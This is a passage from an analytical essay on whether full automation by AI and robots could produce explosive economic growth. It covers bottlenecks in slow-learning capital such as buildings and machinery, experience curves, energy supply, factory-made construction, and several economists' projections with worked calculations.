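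They first ask how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20%. But the formula assumes that all other workers and machines stay in their current tasks. If the displaced workers and equipment could do the remaining tasks equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by almost 80% (own calculation).

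Jones and Tonetti use ChatGPT's estimates of past automation to project growth over time. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. In these estimates, the automated share for American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They combined the estimates with official data on output, labour and capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

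They find that most productivity growth came from using machines for more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their existing machines had kept improving at the same rate, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. But this result depends on the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people, which falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 if firms automated at only half the rate given by ChatGPT.

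The March 2026 version of the paper has two main projections. If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

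Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed between versions. Their January draft projected a gain of 19% in 2060. In the July version, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because firms might automate much sooner than the model allows.

Small changes matter because the slower projection is already close to an explosion. Its long-run growth rate is Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth produces further growth through new ideas and automation. Growth explodes if Φ exceeds one. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing by 1% a year, the economy eventually grows by 19% a year, though reaching that rate takes a very long time. The long-run rate would be 9% with Φ at 0.90 and 49% with Φ at 0.98 (own calculation).

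In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth can't speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come later. The fast doublings that Davidson and Hadshar describe begin only after that point.

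### When factories can make the scarce input

In all of Jones and Tonetti's projections, human labour is the slow input. The workforce grows by 1% a year, and people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. If some tasks always need people, total output eventually grows by only about 1.5% a year, doubling every 46 years, however good the machines become (own calculation).

The result is very different if robots can do every task and the slow input is buildings that never get cheaper. If buildings again start at 80% of costs and the elasticity is also 0.3, an economy with almost free robots doubles every 8.7 months (own calculation). When buildings are scarce, the economy can make more of them, which it can't do with people.

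Jones and Tonetti also find that full automation leads to explosive growth. But their projections assume that machines improve at the same rate in every task, so no kind of capital can fall behind the others. The projections therefore can't show whether slow improvement in buildings would stop the acceleration.

A single task that only people could do would bring back the slow case. For example, if every new factory needed a week of a human inspector's time, the number of inspectors would eventually limit how many factories could open, even if robots did everything else.

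### How slow progress spreads

A slowly improving industry holds back growth more if other industries use its products as capital. *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) divides the American private economy into 16 sectors and traces which of them supply materials and capital goods to the others. Construction and durable goods (which include machinery, vehicles and electronics) together make close to 80% of the capital used in almost every sector. The table shows how much GDP growth would rise in the long run if a sector's productivity grew one percentage point faster.

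| Sector | Share of GDP | Rise in GDP growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 13% | 0.42 |
| Professional and business services | 9% | 0.25 |
| Construction | 5% | 0.17 |
| Housing services | 9% | 0.09 |
| Education and health | 6% | 0.06 |

Construction affects GDP growth more than three times as much as its size suggests, because cheaper buildings help every other sector expand. Productivity growth in construction fell from about 5% a year in the early 1950s to close to zero by 1980. Foerster and colleagues estimate that this lowered GDP growth by roughly one percentage point. A later slowdown in durable goods lowered it by almost two points between 2000 and 2018. Over the whole period, trend growth fell by nearly three points, and no sector steadily raised it by a significant amount.

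The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Foerster and colleagues study only changes lasting more than 17 years, which leaves eight independent observations for each series. Their construction figures also depend on the official price index, which may overstate the industry's decline. On the other hand, they assume an elasticity of substitution of one, so a slow sector's share of spending does not rise as its products become relatively expensive. With a lower elasticity, a slow sector would hold back growth more the longer it lagged.

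Their simplest example suggests that capital-making industries would matter far more in an automated economy. If one sector makes all capital goods and capital earns a share α of income, each extra percentage point of progress in that sector adds a further α/(1−α) points to growth by making capital cheaper. With a capital share of 35%, roughly the American average since 1950, this effect is about half a point. With a share of 80% it is four points, and with 95% it is nineteen (own calculation). At 100%, the formula has no finite answer because growth keeps accelerating.

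An industry can also benefit from progress in other industries. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, measured prices relative to wages in 35 industries across 40 countries. Prices fell by an average of 1.06% a year because of the industries' own progress and by another 1.65% because their inputs became cheaper. The effect of cheaper inputs was larger in 64% of cases. Factories may therefore become cheaper to build even if builders learn nothing, provided steel, cement and cranes become cheaper. This could matter a great deal once robots do the construction work, because materials, services and machinery would then make up nearly all the cost of a building. But it helps only if suppliers improve, and steel and crane makers also need buildings and machines.

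Suppliers that improve slowly may also make it harder for their customers to innovate. For example, a car maker with an excellent electric motor may still have to wait for a better battery. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) argue in *Bottlenecks* that this explains a substantial part of the American productivity slowdown, because progress became concentrated in a few industries such as electronics. They estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if progress had been spread as evenly as in 1977–87.

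They also predict, in a passage quoted in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, that productivity will take off rapidly if the lagging industries ever catch up. This prediction, which they call "perhaps even rash", could test their theory. The published *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* argues that their account leaves out the main turning points in American productivity: the slowdown of the early 1970s, the recovery of the mid-1990s and the slowdown a decade later. A theory of the slowdown should explain its timing, so the estimate that growth would have doubled needs some caution.

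If this mechanism is real, robot makers might learn more slowly when their suppliers stagnate, an effect the cost-share formula leaves out. The size of this effect depends on how ideas spread. *Interdependent Total Factor Productivity in an Input-Output model* (Bombarde and Krause, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which an industry's long-run productivity growth is the sum of the growth from its own efforts and a fraction of its suppliers' growth. In this model, a stagnant supplier adds nothing to its customers' growth but doesn't cancel out the progress they make themselves. The paper does not estimate the size of the effect.

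### From a few per cent to annual doubling

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who expect bottlenecks to prevent explosive growth rarely work out how much growth the bottlenecks would allow. This is only partly fair to the economists above. They do give numbers, but for economies that need human workers, and none of them gives a maximum growth rate for an economy that doesn't. Binder's input-output calculation gives one, and finds that such an economy could double about once a year with existing methods.

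Erdil and Besiroglu think the supply of labour explains why growth has been so slow. In the growth models they favour, output can't grow much faster than population for long, which fits a historical maximum of about 3% a year. If they are right, we can't tell from the historical record whether some other bottleneck would limit growth to 30% or 100% a year, because no economy at the technological frontier has grown at close to those rates. An economy growing at 3% a year takes two centuries to double eight or nine times, which an economy that doubled annually would do in less than a decade.

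For the same reason, slow growth in the past is no evidence that annual doubling is possible. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their prediction applies models to conditions in which nobody has tested them, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year. It points out that economists fit very different growth models to the same history and still disagree about which is right. This disagreement is an equally good reason to distrust precise forecasts of an explosion and forecasts that weak links will prevent one.

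The historical record is more informative about whether growth would keep speeding up after the first few doublings. For doubling times to fall from a year to days, as in Davidson and Hadshar's scenario, slow-learning capital would have to improve much faster than it has, or fast-learning goods would have to replace it. Computing improved enormously for decades without causing either on a large scale.

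A 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek gives a reason to expect more. Each field of research has diminishing returns, but discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and these spillovers can offset the diminishing returns. Suppose that without spillovers, doubling research effort in both robotics and construction would improve each technology by 0.4 of a doubling. If each field also gains half of the other's progress, both improve by 0.8 of a doubling. If each gains 60%, both improve by a full doubling, and the diminishing returns disappear (own example).

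Such spillovers would matter most for industries that have learned slowly, because robotics and AI could supply the ideas that builders and machine makers have lacked. But builders have had rapidly improving computers for half a century, and their measured productivity has still stagnated or fallen.

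## Why do some capital goods learn slowly, and would advanced AI change that?

Even with computers, people have had to design each building, train each crew and do the work. AI and robots could take over all of that. How much this would help depends on why the costs of some goods fall slowly as producers gain experience. The most likely causes are parts that depend closely on one another, the need to adapt each unit to its site, and units so large that producers build only a few. AI could weaken all of these, but most of its benefits would lower a good's cost only once, without increasing the saving from each later doubling of cumulative production. For doubling times to keep shrinking, AI would have to make designs easier to improve or test ever more ideas per unit built.

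### Complexity and customisation

*Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) sorted low-carbon technologies by design complexity and need for customisation, and reviewed their learning rates.

Design complexity depends on how many components a product has and how much they depend on one another. In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggests asking whether changing one component forces changes to many others, and whether engineers know what those changes should be. A phone works the same with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with much longer blades may fall apart unless its makers redesign the rest of it.

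Capital goods differ in how much producers must customise each unit for its site. A solar panel looks much the same in India and Switzerland. A rooftop installation needs some adjustment to fit the roof, and a renovation has to fit one particular building.

Malhotra and Schmidt sort products into three levels of complexity and three levels of customisation. They expect costs to fall fastest for products that are both simple and standardised, such as solar panels. They expect the slowest learning for products that are either very complex, such as nuclear reactors, or fully customised, such as renovations, even if they do well on the other characteristic. They place wind turbines and cars in between.

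The learning rates of solar panels, onshore wind turbines and reactors fit this order. But Malhotra and Schmidt designed the grid to explain already published rates, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. They also call for more systematic and replicable ways of measuring both characteristics.

By the same tests, a factory hall has a fairly simple design but needs adapting to the ground, the climate and the machinery inside. A machine tool is more standardised, but its parts depend closely on one another (own classification).

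Customisation slows learning because knowledge gained on one project may not apply to the next. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, find reason to separate learning that transfers widely from learning that stays local, even within a single project. Makers of battery packs learn from worldwide production, since an improvement to the production line works wherever the customer lives. Installers learn mostly from nearby projects, because labour markets, permits and competition differ by region. In solar power plants, design and installation typically make up 35–64% of the total cost, and their costs have fallen more slowly than those of the hardware, according to MIT's *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*.

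Atouife and Jenkins also think a more global view is defensible, because international engineering firms carry knowledge between countries and some suppliers sell complete modular plants.

AI should be very good at spreading this knowledge. A construction firm loses know-how when a crew disbands, but an AI system that had run one site could run thousands, with the full records of all the others. Suppose four regions of equal size have each learned only from their own projects. Pooling their records would give each region four times as much experience, which is two doublings. Costs would fall by 19% at a learning rate of 10% and by 36% at 20% (own calculation). Rival countries might refuse to share, though, and ground conditions would still differ from site to site. Even with perfect sharing, the next doubling of experience would cut costs by the same percentage as before.

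Standardisation could have a more lasting effect. Malhotra told Roberts that early wind turbines came in many designs for different local conditions. Manufacturers later settled on a standard core and adapted only certain features, such as blade coatings for deserts or cold climates. Builders of robot factories could likewise settle on one design and change little except the foundations.

Some complexity seems to speed up learning, provided it is in the production process. Schmidt described research, unpublished at the time, suggesting that products need a fairly complex production process to reach high learning rates, because each step can be improved. A stone axe takes perhaps five steps to make, while a solar panel takes hundreds, and manufacturers saved a lot of silicon by learning to slice it more thinly. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in lithium-ion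 batteries. Cathode production and cell assembly had higher learning rates than simpler processes such as making metal foil, although the paper leaves a precise definition of complexity to later work.

Buildings consist largely of bulk materials such as concrete, which take few steps to make and place. AI can improve those steps, but their small number limits how much it can gain.

### Why connected parts slow learning

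McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of how connections between a product's components slow progress. Each component has its own cost, and changing one also changes the costs of those that depend on it, forming a cluster of d components including the original. In the model, engineers pick a component at random, draw new random costs for its whole cluster, and keep the change only if the cluster's total cost falls.

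Suppose the possible costs of a component range evenly from 0 to 1 and its present cost is 0.1. If nothing else depends on it, one random draw in ten is an improvement. Once its cost has halved to 0.05, only one draw in twenty is an improvement.

Suppose a change affects four components, each costing 0.1. It is an improvement only if the four new costs add up to less than 0.4, which happens about once in 940 draws. After all four costs have halved, an improvement happens once in 15,000 draws. Improvements are then sixteen times rarer than before, whereas halving the cost of the independent component makes them only twice as rare (own example).

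In the long run, the cost c falls with the number of attempts t as:

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals one in the examples above. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, the result is an experience curve with b = 1/(γd). Halving the cost then takes γd doublings of cumulative production, the number Davidson and Hadshar collected for each sector.

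In the model, the total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of learning, so a product with a thousand independent parts eventually learns as fast as one with ten. But when some parts have more connections than others, the slowest-improving part comes to dominate the total cost, just as slow-learning capital does in the economy. Progress then tends to come in occasional large steps, because engineers rarely improve that part but can save a lot when they do.

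McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model by comparing engineers' maps of the connections within products with the products' cost records. But γ is hard to measure separately, so a product whose costs fell faster than the model predicts from its connections might have had components that were easier to improve. The model also assumes that engineers try changes at random, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better.

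Even so, AI could have two different effects in the model. If AI tests ten times as many designs at every stage, t is ten times as large, which lowers the cost but leaves the exponent unchanged. If AI redesigns the product so that each change affects two components instead of four, the learning rate rises from 16% to 29% with γ at one (own calculation). McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up progress by reducing the connections between components.

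How far designers can separate the parts of a capital good depends on the physics. A standard electrical connector can separate a machine's motor from its controls, but a heavier crane still needs stronger columns and deeper foundations.

### The size and number of units

Smaller products tend to learn faster. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared energy technologies from small devices to large power plants and found that unit size statistically explains about a third of the variation in learning rates. The share is the same when they count units instead of capacity, which removes the savings from making each unit larger.

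Bart Sweerts, Remko Detz and Bob van der Zwaan found a similar tendency among 41 energy technologies, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020). They warn that the underlying studies use different methods and cover technologies at different stages of maturity. Size may also be a proxy for complexity. Wilson and colleagues find that, among devices households and firms use directly, cheaper units have far fewer parts.

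The usual explanation, that small units give producers more practice, doesn't show why each doubling of output should save more. Learning rates already measure the saving per doubling, and going from one reactor to two is as much a doubling as going from one million solar panels to two million. Small units do explain why panel makers go through more doublings. One gigawatt of capacity takes a single large reactor or about 2.5 million 400-watt panels, so panel makers go through about 21 doublings on the way to their first gigawatt (own calculation).

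Faster and cheaper testing might speed up learning. A solar panel maker can try a change on one production line, compare the results with another line and drop it if it fails, but a reactor builder has to wait for the next reactor. Climateer's *Which Technologies Have Learning Curves?* points out that testing a new idea can take ten years, because that much time can pass between a reactor's feasibility study and its start-up. By then the rules or the design may have changed. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that later American reactors have cost more than the first of their kind.

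Building larger units saves money directly but leaves fewer chances to practise. Pratama and colleagues illustrate this with a technology that initially costs $100 per kilowatt and saves the same percentage from doubling the size of a unit as from doubling the number of units. Building a thousand one-megawatt units brings the cost down to $6 per kilowatt. Units of 125 megawatts start at $14, and building eight of them also brings the cost down to $6. If repetition saves more than size does, many small units are the better choice.

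Robots could shorten the wait between one large unit and the next, and a self-replicating economy would eventually build large power plants by the thousand, so a lack of practice would matter much less. But building more reactors would not by itself make their parts less dependent on one another, so each doubling of cumulative production might still reduce costs only slightly.

### Would superintelligent AI have a steeper curve?

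Davidson and Hadshar assume AI that thinks as well as the best people but no better. In the online discussion of their note, one reader argued that a more intelligent system should have a better experience curve. The reader expected a superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings to halve costs because it could learn with fewer experiments and less practical experience.

Davidson disagreed. If AI learns ten times as much from each robot it makes, then doubling production gives it twenty times as much effective experience as people had before. Costs drop suddenly, then follow the old curve again. For example, if factories run with human intelligence would reach monthly doubling once there were 100 billion robots, factories run by superintelligent AI would reach it at 10 billion.

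In the experience curve formula, a tenfold increase in effective experience, or about 3.3 doublings, multiplies the cost by 10^(−b) and leaves b unchanged. It cuts costs by 54% at a learning rate of 21%, but by only 21% at a rate of 7% (own calculation). It doesn't cut the cost of a good with no learning at all, so the extra experience helps least with the goods that most limit growth.

The table compares a one-off gain with a steeper learning curve for a good with a 7% learning rate. The last column doubles the exponent b, which raises the learning rate to 13.5% (own calculation).

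| Doublings of production | Cost with the human curve | Cost with ten times the experience | Cost with twice the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 63 | 65 |
| 5 | 70 | 55 | 48 |
| 10 | 48 | 38 | 23 |

The steeper curve overtakes the one-off gain after a little over three doublings, and the gap keeps growing.

For goods with a long history, the one-off gain might also arrive gradually. The table assumes that AI can also learn ten times as much from past production. If it learns more only from units it makes itself, there is no immediate saving, but the first doubling of cumulative production brings as much learning as about three and a half ordinary doublings (own calculation).

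The reader replied with a thought experiment in which mediocre ten-year-olds build robots with their wealthy parents' money. The reader doubted that the children would need ten times as many robots to reach a given price but otherwise follow the same curve as Tesla, and predicted that data on car companies would show somewhat different slopes from one company to another.

Davidson thought the children might never make a working robot, or might get stuck at a very high price and stop learning. Perhaps human learning also plateaus, and superintelligent AI would continue past that point. Davidson also thought car companies' learning-curve slopes could differ for a while, because companies start with different technology or learn different amounts per car, but should become the same over several orders of magnitude of production.

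Davidson also objected that a permanently steeper learning curve implies an ever larger advantage. If AI had twice the human exponent, it would learn as much from ten doublings of experience as people would from twenty, which is about a thousand times as much experience (own calculation). Davidson saw no reason why an advantage that started at tenfold should grow so much.

The reader answered that this happens when people reach a plateau and AI doesn't. It also happens whenever engineers get right the first time what others could reach only by trial and error. Modern engineers with physics and precise measurements can build a rope bridge that carries the required weight on the first attempt, while an ancient society might have needed a thousand failures. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a cooking step to remove it, while traditional cultures might have taken thousands of years to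 find a similar solution.

Davidson called these great points but still described the plateau as the same curve with a ceiling for people. When a technology nears its limits, producers need research to find a new one before progress resumes. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AI could have a better slope if experience curves flatten because people become less productive as technology gets more complex. But Davidson thought the usual explanation was that each improvement takes more work, whoever does it.

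The rope bridge led Davidson to consider a further possibility. People had to discover the scientific method, which then let them learn far more from each experiment. Superintelligent AI might find equally good ways of organising research and gain a 10,000-to-one advantage. This could still be a one-off gain, or it could arrive gradually and look much like a permanently steeper learning curve. At a learning rate of 7%, a 10,000-to-one advantage would cut costs by 62% in total (own calculation).

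The model of connected parts suggests that the reader would be right if an AI could calculate a design's result in advance. With four connected components, random trials succeed once in 940 attempts at first and once in 15,000 after costs have halved. The AI would still have to search through designs in simulation, but it would need to build only the successful one each time. Its advantage over trial and error would therefore rise from 940 to 15,000, which is the growing ratio that Davidson doubted.

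This also explains how AI could sustain a steeper learning curve. If it runs four times as many useful simulated trials each time production doubles, a learning rate of 7% becomes 13.5% (last column of the table). This lasts only while computing grows faster than production and the simulations remain accurate. Engineers already calculate the loads on a steel frame reliably, so AI may prevent fewer failures there than in a new chemical process. Neither side of the discussion offered cost data, and the comparison of car companies would be weak evidence unless it covered a very large range of production.

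### Gains from better management

AI could also bring ordinary plants closer to the best existing ones. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses official American data showing that manufacturing plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant in their industry.

Better management would close only part of the gap. Some plants look productive because they are well located or charge higher prices, and measurement errors make others look better or worse than they are. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues attribute about a third of the spread to management, research, information technology and workers' education. Binder uses their estimate and assumes that AI could make up for differences in all four, which would raise an average factory's output per unit of input by about an eighth (own calculation). Outside manufacturing,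 Binder assumes a gain of 10%.

The effect on growth is modest because Binder assumes that half of this gain saves only labour, which robots already make cheap, while the other half saves all inputs equally. In the earlier two-industry example, getting 6% more output from the same inputs would raise growth from 0.80 to 0.89 a year and shorten the doubling time by about a month (own calculation). The even split is uncertain because economists have not directly measured which inputs the more productive plants save.

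Davidson and Hadshar expect much more from AI management, which they think could make factories reproduce two to four times as fast. Their estimate is higher partly because they treat firms two standard deviations above average as a guide to what good management can achieve, without removing the effects of prices, location and measurement errors. Binder's adjustment seems right for an AI that copies the best current practice. An AI that ran factories better than any person could do more, but we can't estimate how much from data on existing plants.

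Either way, plants can catch up with best practice only once.

### Research on the slowest parts

Real engineers can choose which component to improve, whereas those in the model pick at random. Suppose a product has seven components, the slowest to improve makes up almost all the cost, and only changes that start with that component can improve it. Engineers who pick at random would start with it a seventh of the time, so always starting with it would give seven times as many useful trials. With four components in its cluster and γ at one, the component would cost almost 40% less than under random choice (own calculation). The learning rate would remain 16% unless the engineers also removed some of the component's connections.

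An automated economy would have a strong reason to direct research at slow-learning capital goods. If robots and computing make up 7% of the cost of copying the economy, a 1% saving on everything else is worth about thirteen times as much as a 1% saving on robots and computing (own calculation). AIs doing research could move to construction or machine tools as soon as these became the main obstacle, without years of retraining. The poor record of builders, many of whom work in small firms that do little research, may therefore understate what a large, deliberate effort could achieve.

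But a slow-learning good also needs far more research for each further saving. In the model, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts at a learning rate of 21% and about a thousand times as many at 7% (own calculation). AI might be able to make that many attempts in simulation, but it would be much harder if each one required a new building or power plant.

Engineers can't yet predict everything that matters, so some attempts to improve complex technologies will bring surprises. IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020) explains that highly complex technologies are extremely difficult to simulate or test in a laboratory, so engineers refine them slowly with data from real plants. Better AI models should reduce the number of surprises, but they will still need measurements from those plants to find their errors.

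Physical processes also take time. Binder finds that even if AI removed all administrative delay, concrete would still have to harden, furnace linings would have to cure, and chip factories would need time to raise the share of working chips. Robots could build ten versions of a furnace at once and test them all in the time it takes to test one. But if the next design depends on how those furnaces perform, its designers still have to wait for the results.

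## Can fast-learning goods replace slow-learning ones?

If a capital good hardly gets cheaper, producers may be able to use something else. Davidson and Hadshar's caveat applies only where no alternative has a better experience curve. Solar panels are a faster-learning alternative to coal plants and reactors, but an economy powered by solar farms and batteries would at first grow little more than half as fast as one using today's fuels. Factory-made buildings have saved some money, but their costs have not fallen steadily. Substitution looks more promising where robots can replace machinery, or where an automated economy can do without something that only people need.

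### Solar power and batteries

A fast-growing economy would have to give up oil even if the alternatives took more capital. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Building a second copy of the world's capital stock would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, including the oil burned along the way. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take at least 2,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could support far more growth, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

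Solar panels have a learning rate of about 20%, and the rate for lithium-ion batteries is broadly similar. A whole solar plant has a lower learning rate than its panels, because design and installation costs have fallen less.

Binder estimates how the switch would affect growth by replacing the whole American energy supply, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn, with one technology at a time. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, and electricity demand rises by only 42%. The table shows the maximum annual growth rate at emergency use, using the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's cost projections for different years.

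| Energy supply | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's fuels | 0.79 | – | – |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Today's fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | – | – |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

At 2030 costs, the economy would double every 18 months with solar power and batteries and every 17 months with nuclear power, compared with every 11 months with today's fuels. At present costs, Binder estimates that an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double. A fast-learning good can therefore slow growth at first, because its learning rate doesn't affect how much capital it requires today.

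At 2023 costs, adding four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time by about nine months. By the cost-share formula, those batteries account for roughly 40% of the cost of copying the whole economy, and about a third at 2035 costs (own calculation). By comparison, robots and their computers make up about 7% of the cost in an economy that uses today's fuels.

Four hours of storage is also too little. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that it was not nearly enough to make solar power reliable. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive. If twelve hours of storage cost three times as much as four, growth at 2030 costs would fall to about 0.27 a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years (own calculation). That is an annual increase of 31%, barely above the threshold for explosive growth, even if nobody consumes anything.

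Some factories could avoid the cost of batteries by stopping at sunset. This makes sense for equipment that is cheap and easy to turn down, such as a plant that makes synthetic fuel. Data centres hold such expensive equipment that it is worth buying batteries to run it all night. Most machine shops and steel mills probably fall between the two. An economy that left them idle overnight would lose much of the benefit of replacing human shifts with robots, which was the largest single gain in Binder's baseline.

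Nuclear power needs no batteries and starts ahead of solar power with storage, even though learning has been slow or absent in reactors. But its growth rate in the table barely improves between 2023 and 2035. The table also leaves out construction time, which would be a large disadvantage for reactors. Wind does better than either, but it is too limited in scale to power a much larger economy, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

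Excluding offices and other things that only human staff need, Binder's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year with today's fuels, 0.48 with present-day solar farms and about 1.5 with free energy. These figures imply that copying a solar energy supply takes about seven times as much of the economy's working time as copying the present one. At a learning rate of 20%, solar power would need almost nine doublings of cumulative production to close that gap (own calculation). Solar panels still supply a small part of the world's energy, so replacing fossil fuels would provide several of those doublings even without economic growth.

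The slower parts of a solar plant make this much harder. Suppose half of the plant's cost falls by 20% per doubling and the other half by only 5%. After nine doublings the plant would cost 38% of what it does now, instead of the 13% it would cost if both halves fell by 20%. Catching up with today's fuels would then take about 25 doublings, or more than 30 million times as many panels as manufacturers have made so far, and the earth does not receive enough sunlight for that many (own calculation). Robots will make installation labour cheap, but Binder's growth rates already include that saving. The remaining slower parts are mostly steel mountings, cables, electrical equipment and groundwork.

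A different solar panel design might help more than further doublings in production of the present one. Much of a panel's mass protects it outdoors for 25 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system that would need to last only one year and could, in theory, take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. It relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce on a large scale.

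### Factory-made buildings

Builders have tried many times to move construction into factories, where learning may be faster. In the United States, this seems to have brought a one-off saving rather than a better learning rate. Manufactured homes, which leave the factory nearly complete, cost roughly half as much per square foot as site-built houses, excluding land, partly because they have simpler designs and lighter foundations. That gap has stayed about the same size for years. In Sweden, factories make the main parts of most detached houses, yet construction costs are among the highest in Europe, partly because wages are high.

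Katerra, an American company founded in 2015, was the most ambitious recent attempt to move construction into factories. It raised about $2 billion to design buildings, make their parts in its own factories and assemble them with its own crews. It expanded into many products and regions at once, its projects ran late and over budget, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2021. Its collapse is weak evidence about the limits of factory production, because a badly run company can fail with a good idea. But it does show that $2 billion and a determined effort were not enough to reproduce the electronics industry's cost declines.

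Several obstacles to factory-made housing come from human customers. Buyers want different houses, towns have different building rules, and each project has to wait for its own permits. Demand also rises and falls with the housing market. A conventional builder can stop hiring subcontractors in a slump, but the owner of a housing factory still has to pay for the building and machinery. The owner of a robot economy could order ten thousand identical halls and keep the factory busy for years.

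Other obstacles would remain. Finished rooms and wall sections take up a lot of lorry space for their weight, and they must be made stronger to survive the journey. Someone still has to prepare the ground and pour the foundations.

Making buildings in factories would also save less in an automated economy. It mainly saves labour, since a factory-made hall needs about as much steel and concrete as one built on site. Once robots do the work, labour is only about 5% of a building's cost, so halving labour costs would lower the total by 2–3% (own calculation).

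Factory production may do more to shorten construction than to make it cheaper. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build one in three to six months. If the average time before a structure comes into use fell from six months to three, the maximum growth rate would rise from 0.68 to 0.73 a year, assuming that equipment arrived without delay.

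### Doing without people's premises

An automated economy can save more on buildings by not constructing those it would need only for human workers. Binder went through every good in the input-output tables and removed what firms buy only because they employ people. The largest saving came from offices, both owned and rented. Binder also removed shops, hotels, payroll and much of management. He kept factories but cut their cost by 10% to exclude toilets, changing rooms and car parks, and cut the cost of vehicles by 10% to exclude cabs and dashboards.

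Assuming construction times as short as Binder thinks AI could make them, these cuts raise the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about twelve months to nine and a half. Binder is more confident in this change in methods than in any other, and that confidence seems well founded, since a site without people needs no offices. Some of the smaller cuts are guesses. For example, an automated firm would not need employment lawyers but might still need auditors, and Binder calls the split between them a crude estimate.

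### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

Firms now buy durable equipment because interest rates are low enough to make waiting years for a return worthwhile. In an economy that doubles every year, output would grow more than a billionfold over the life of a thirty-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of its working life. Firms would do better to build a cheaper, less durable machine and use the savings to build something else.

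Suppose a factory hall costs $100 and loses $3 of value a year, while a lighter version costs $80 and loses $4.40. At an interest rate of 5%, interest and lost value come to $8 a year for the durable hall and $8.40 for the lighter one, so a firm today should choose the durable hall. If capital can earn 80% a year, the durable hall costs $83 a year and the lighter one $68.40 (own example). The lighter hall would last about 18 years instead of 33, but by then the economy would be so much larger that replacing it would take a trivial share of output.

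Physical requirements limit how cheap designers can make capital goods. The weight of a building sets the size of its foundations, and the current in a power line sets the thickness of the wire. Furnace linings fail if they are too thin for the heat. Binder therefore sets a limit for each kind of capital good. Using capital as cheap as these limits allow would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 a year. Factory halls and other non-residential structures account for about half of the gain, so cheaper designs could reduce how much some of the slowest-learning goods hold back growth.

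The limits are weak evidence because the AI model Claude estimated them without any data from real redesigns. It listed the main components of each good and judged which ones had room for savings. Binder thinks a uniform 10% reduction in capital is probably conservative, but is not sure that producers could reach the limits. The errors for individual goods may partly cancel out, but not if Claude overestimated the possible savings for structures in general, since so much of the gain depends on them.

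### More robots and less machinery

Robots can also replace slow-learning capital directly, since a firm with cheap robots could use simpler machines and more robot labour. Binder models this with an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, and lets each industry choose the cheapest mix. In the central case, half of the industries cut their machinery and buildings per unit of output by more than 50%, and half more than double their use of robots and computers.

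Binder warns against taking the results too seriously. The model extrapolates from small changes in wages and keeps the amount of materials fixed, although extra labour might save some materials too, for example by sorting scrap or cutting parts more carefully.

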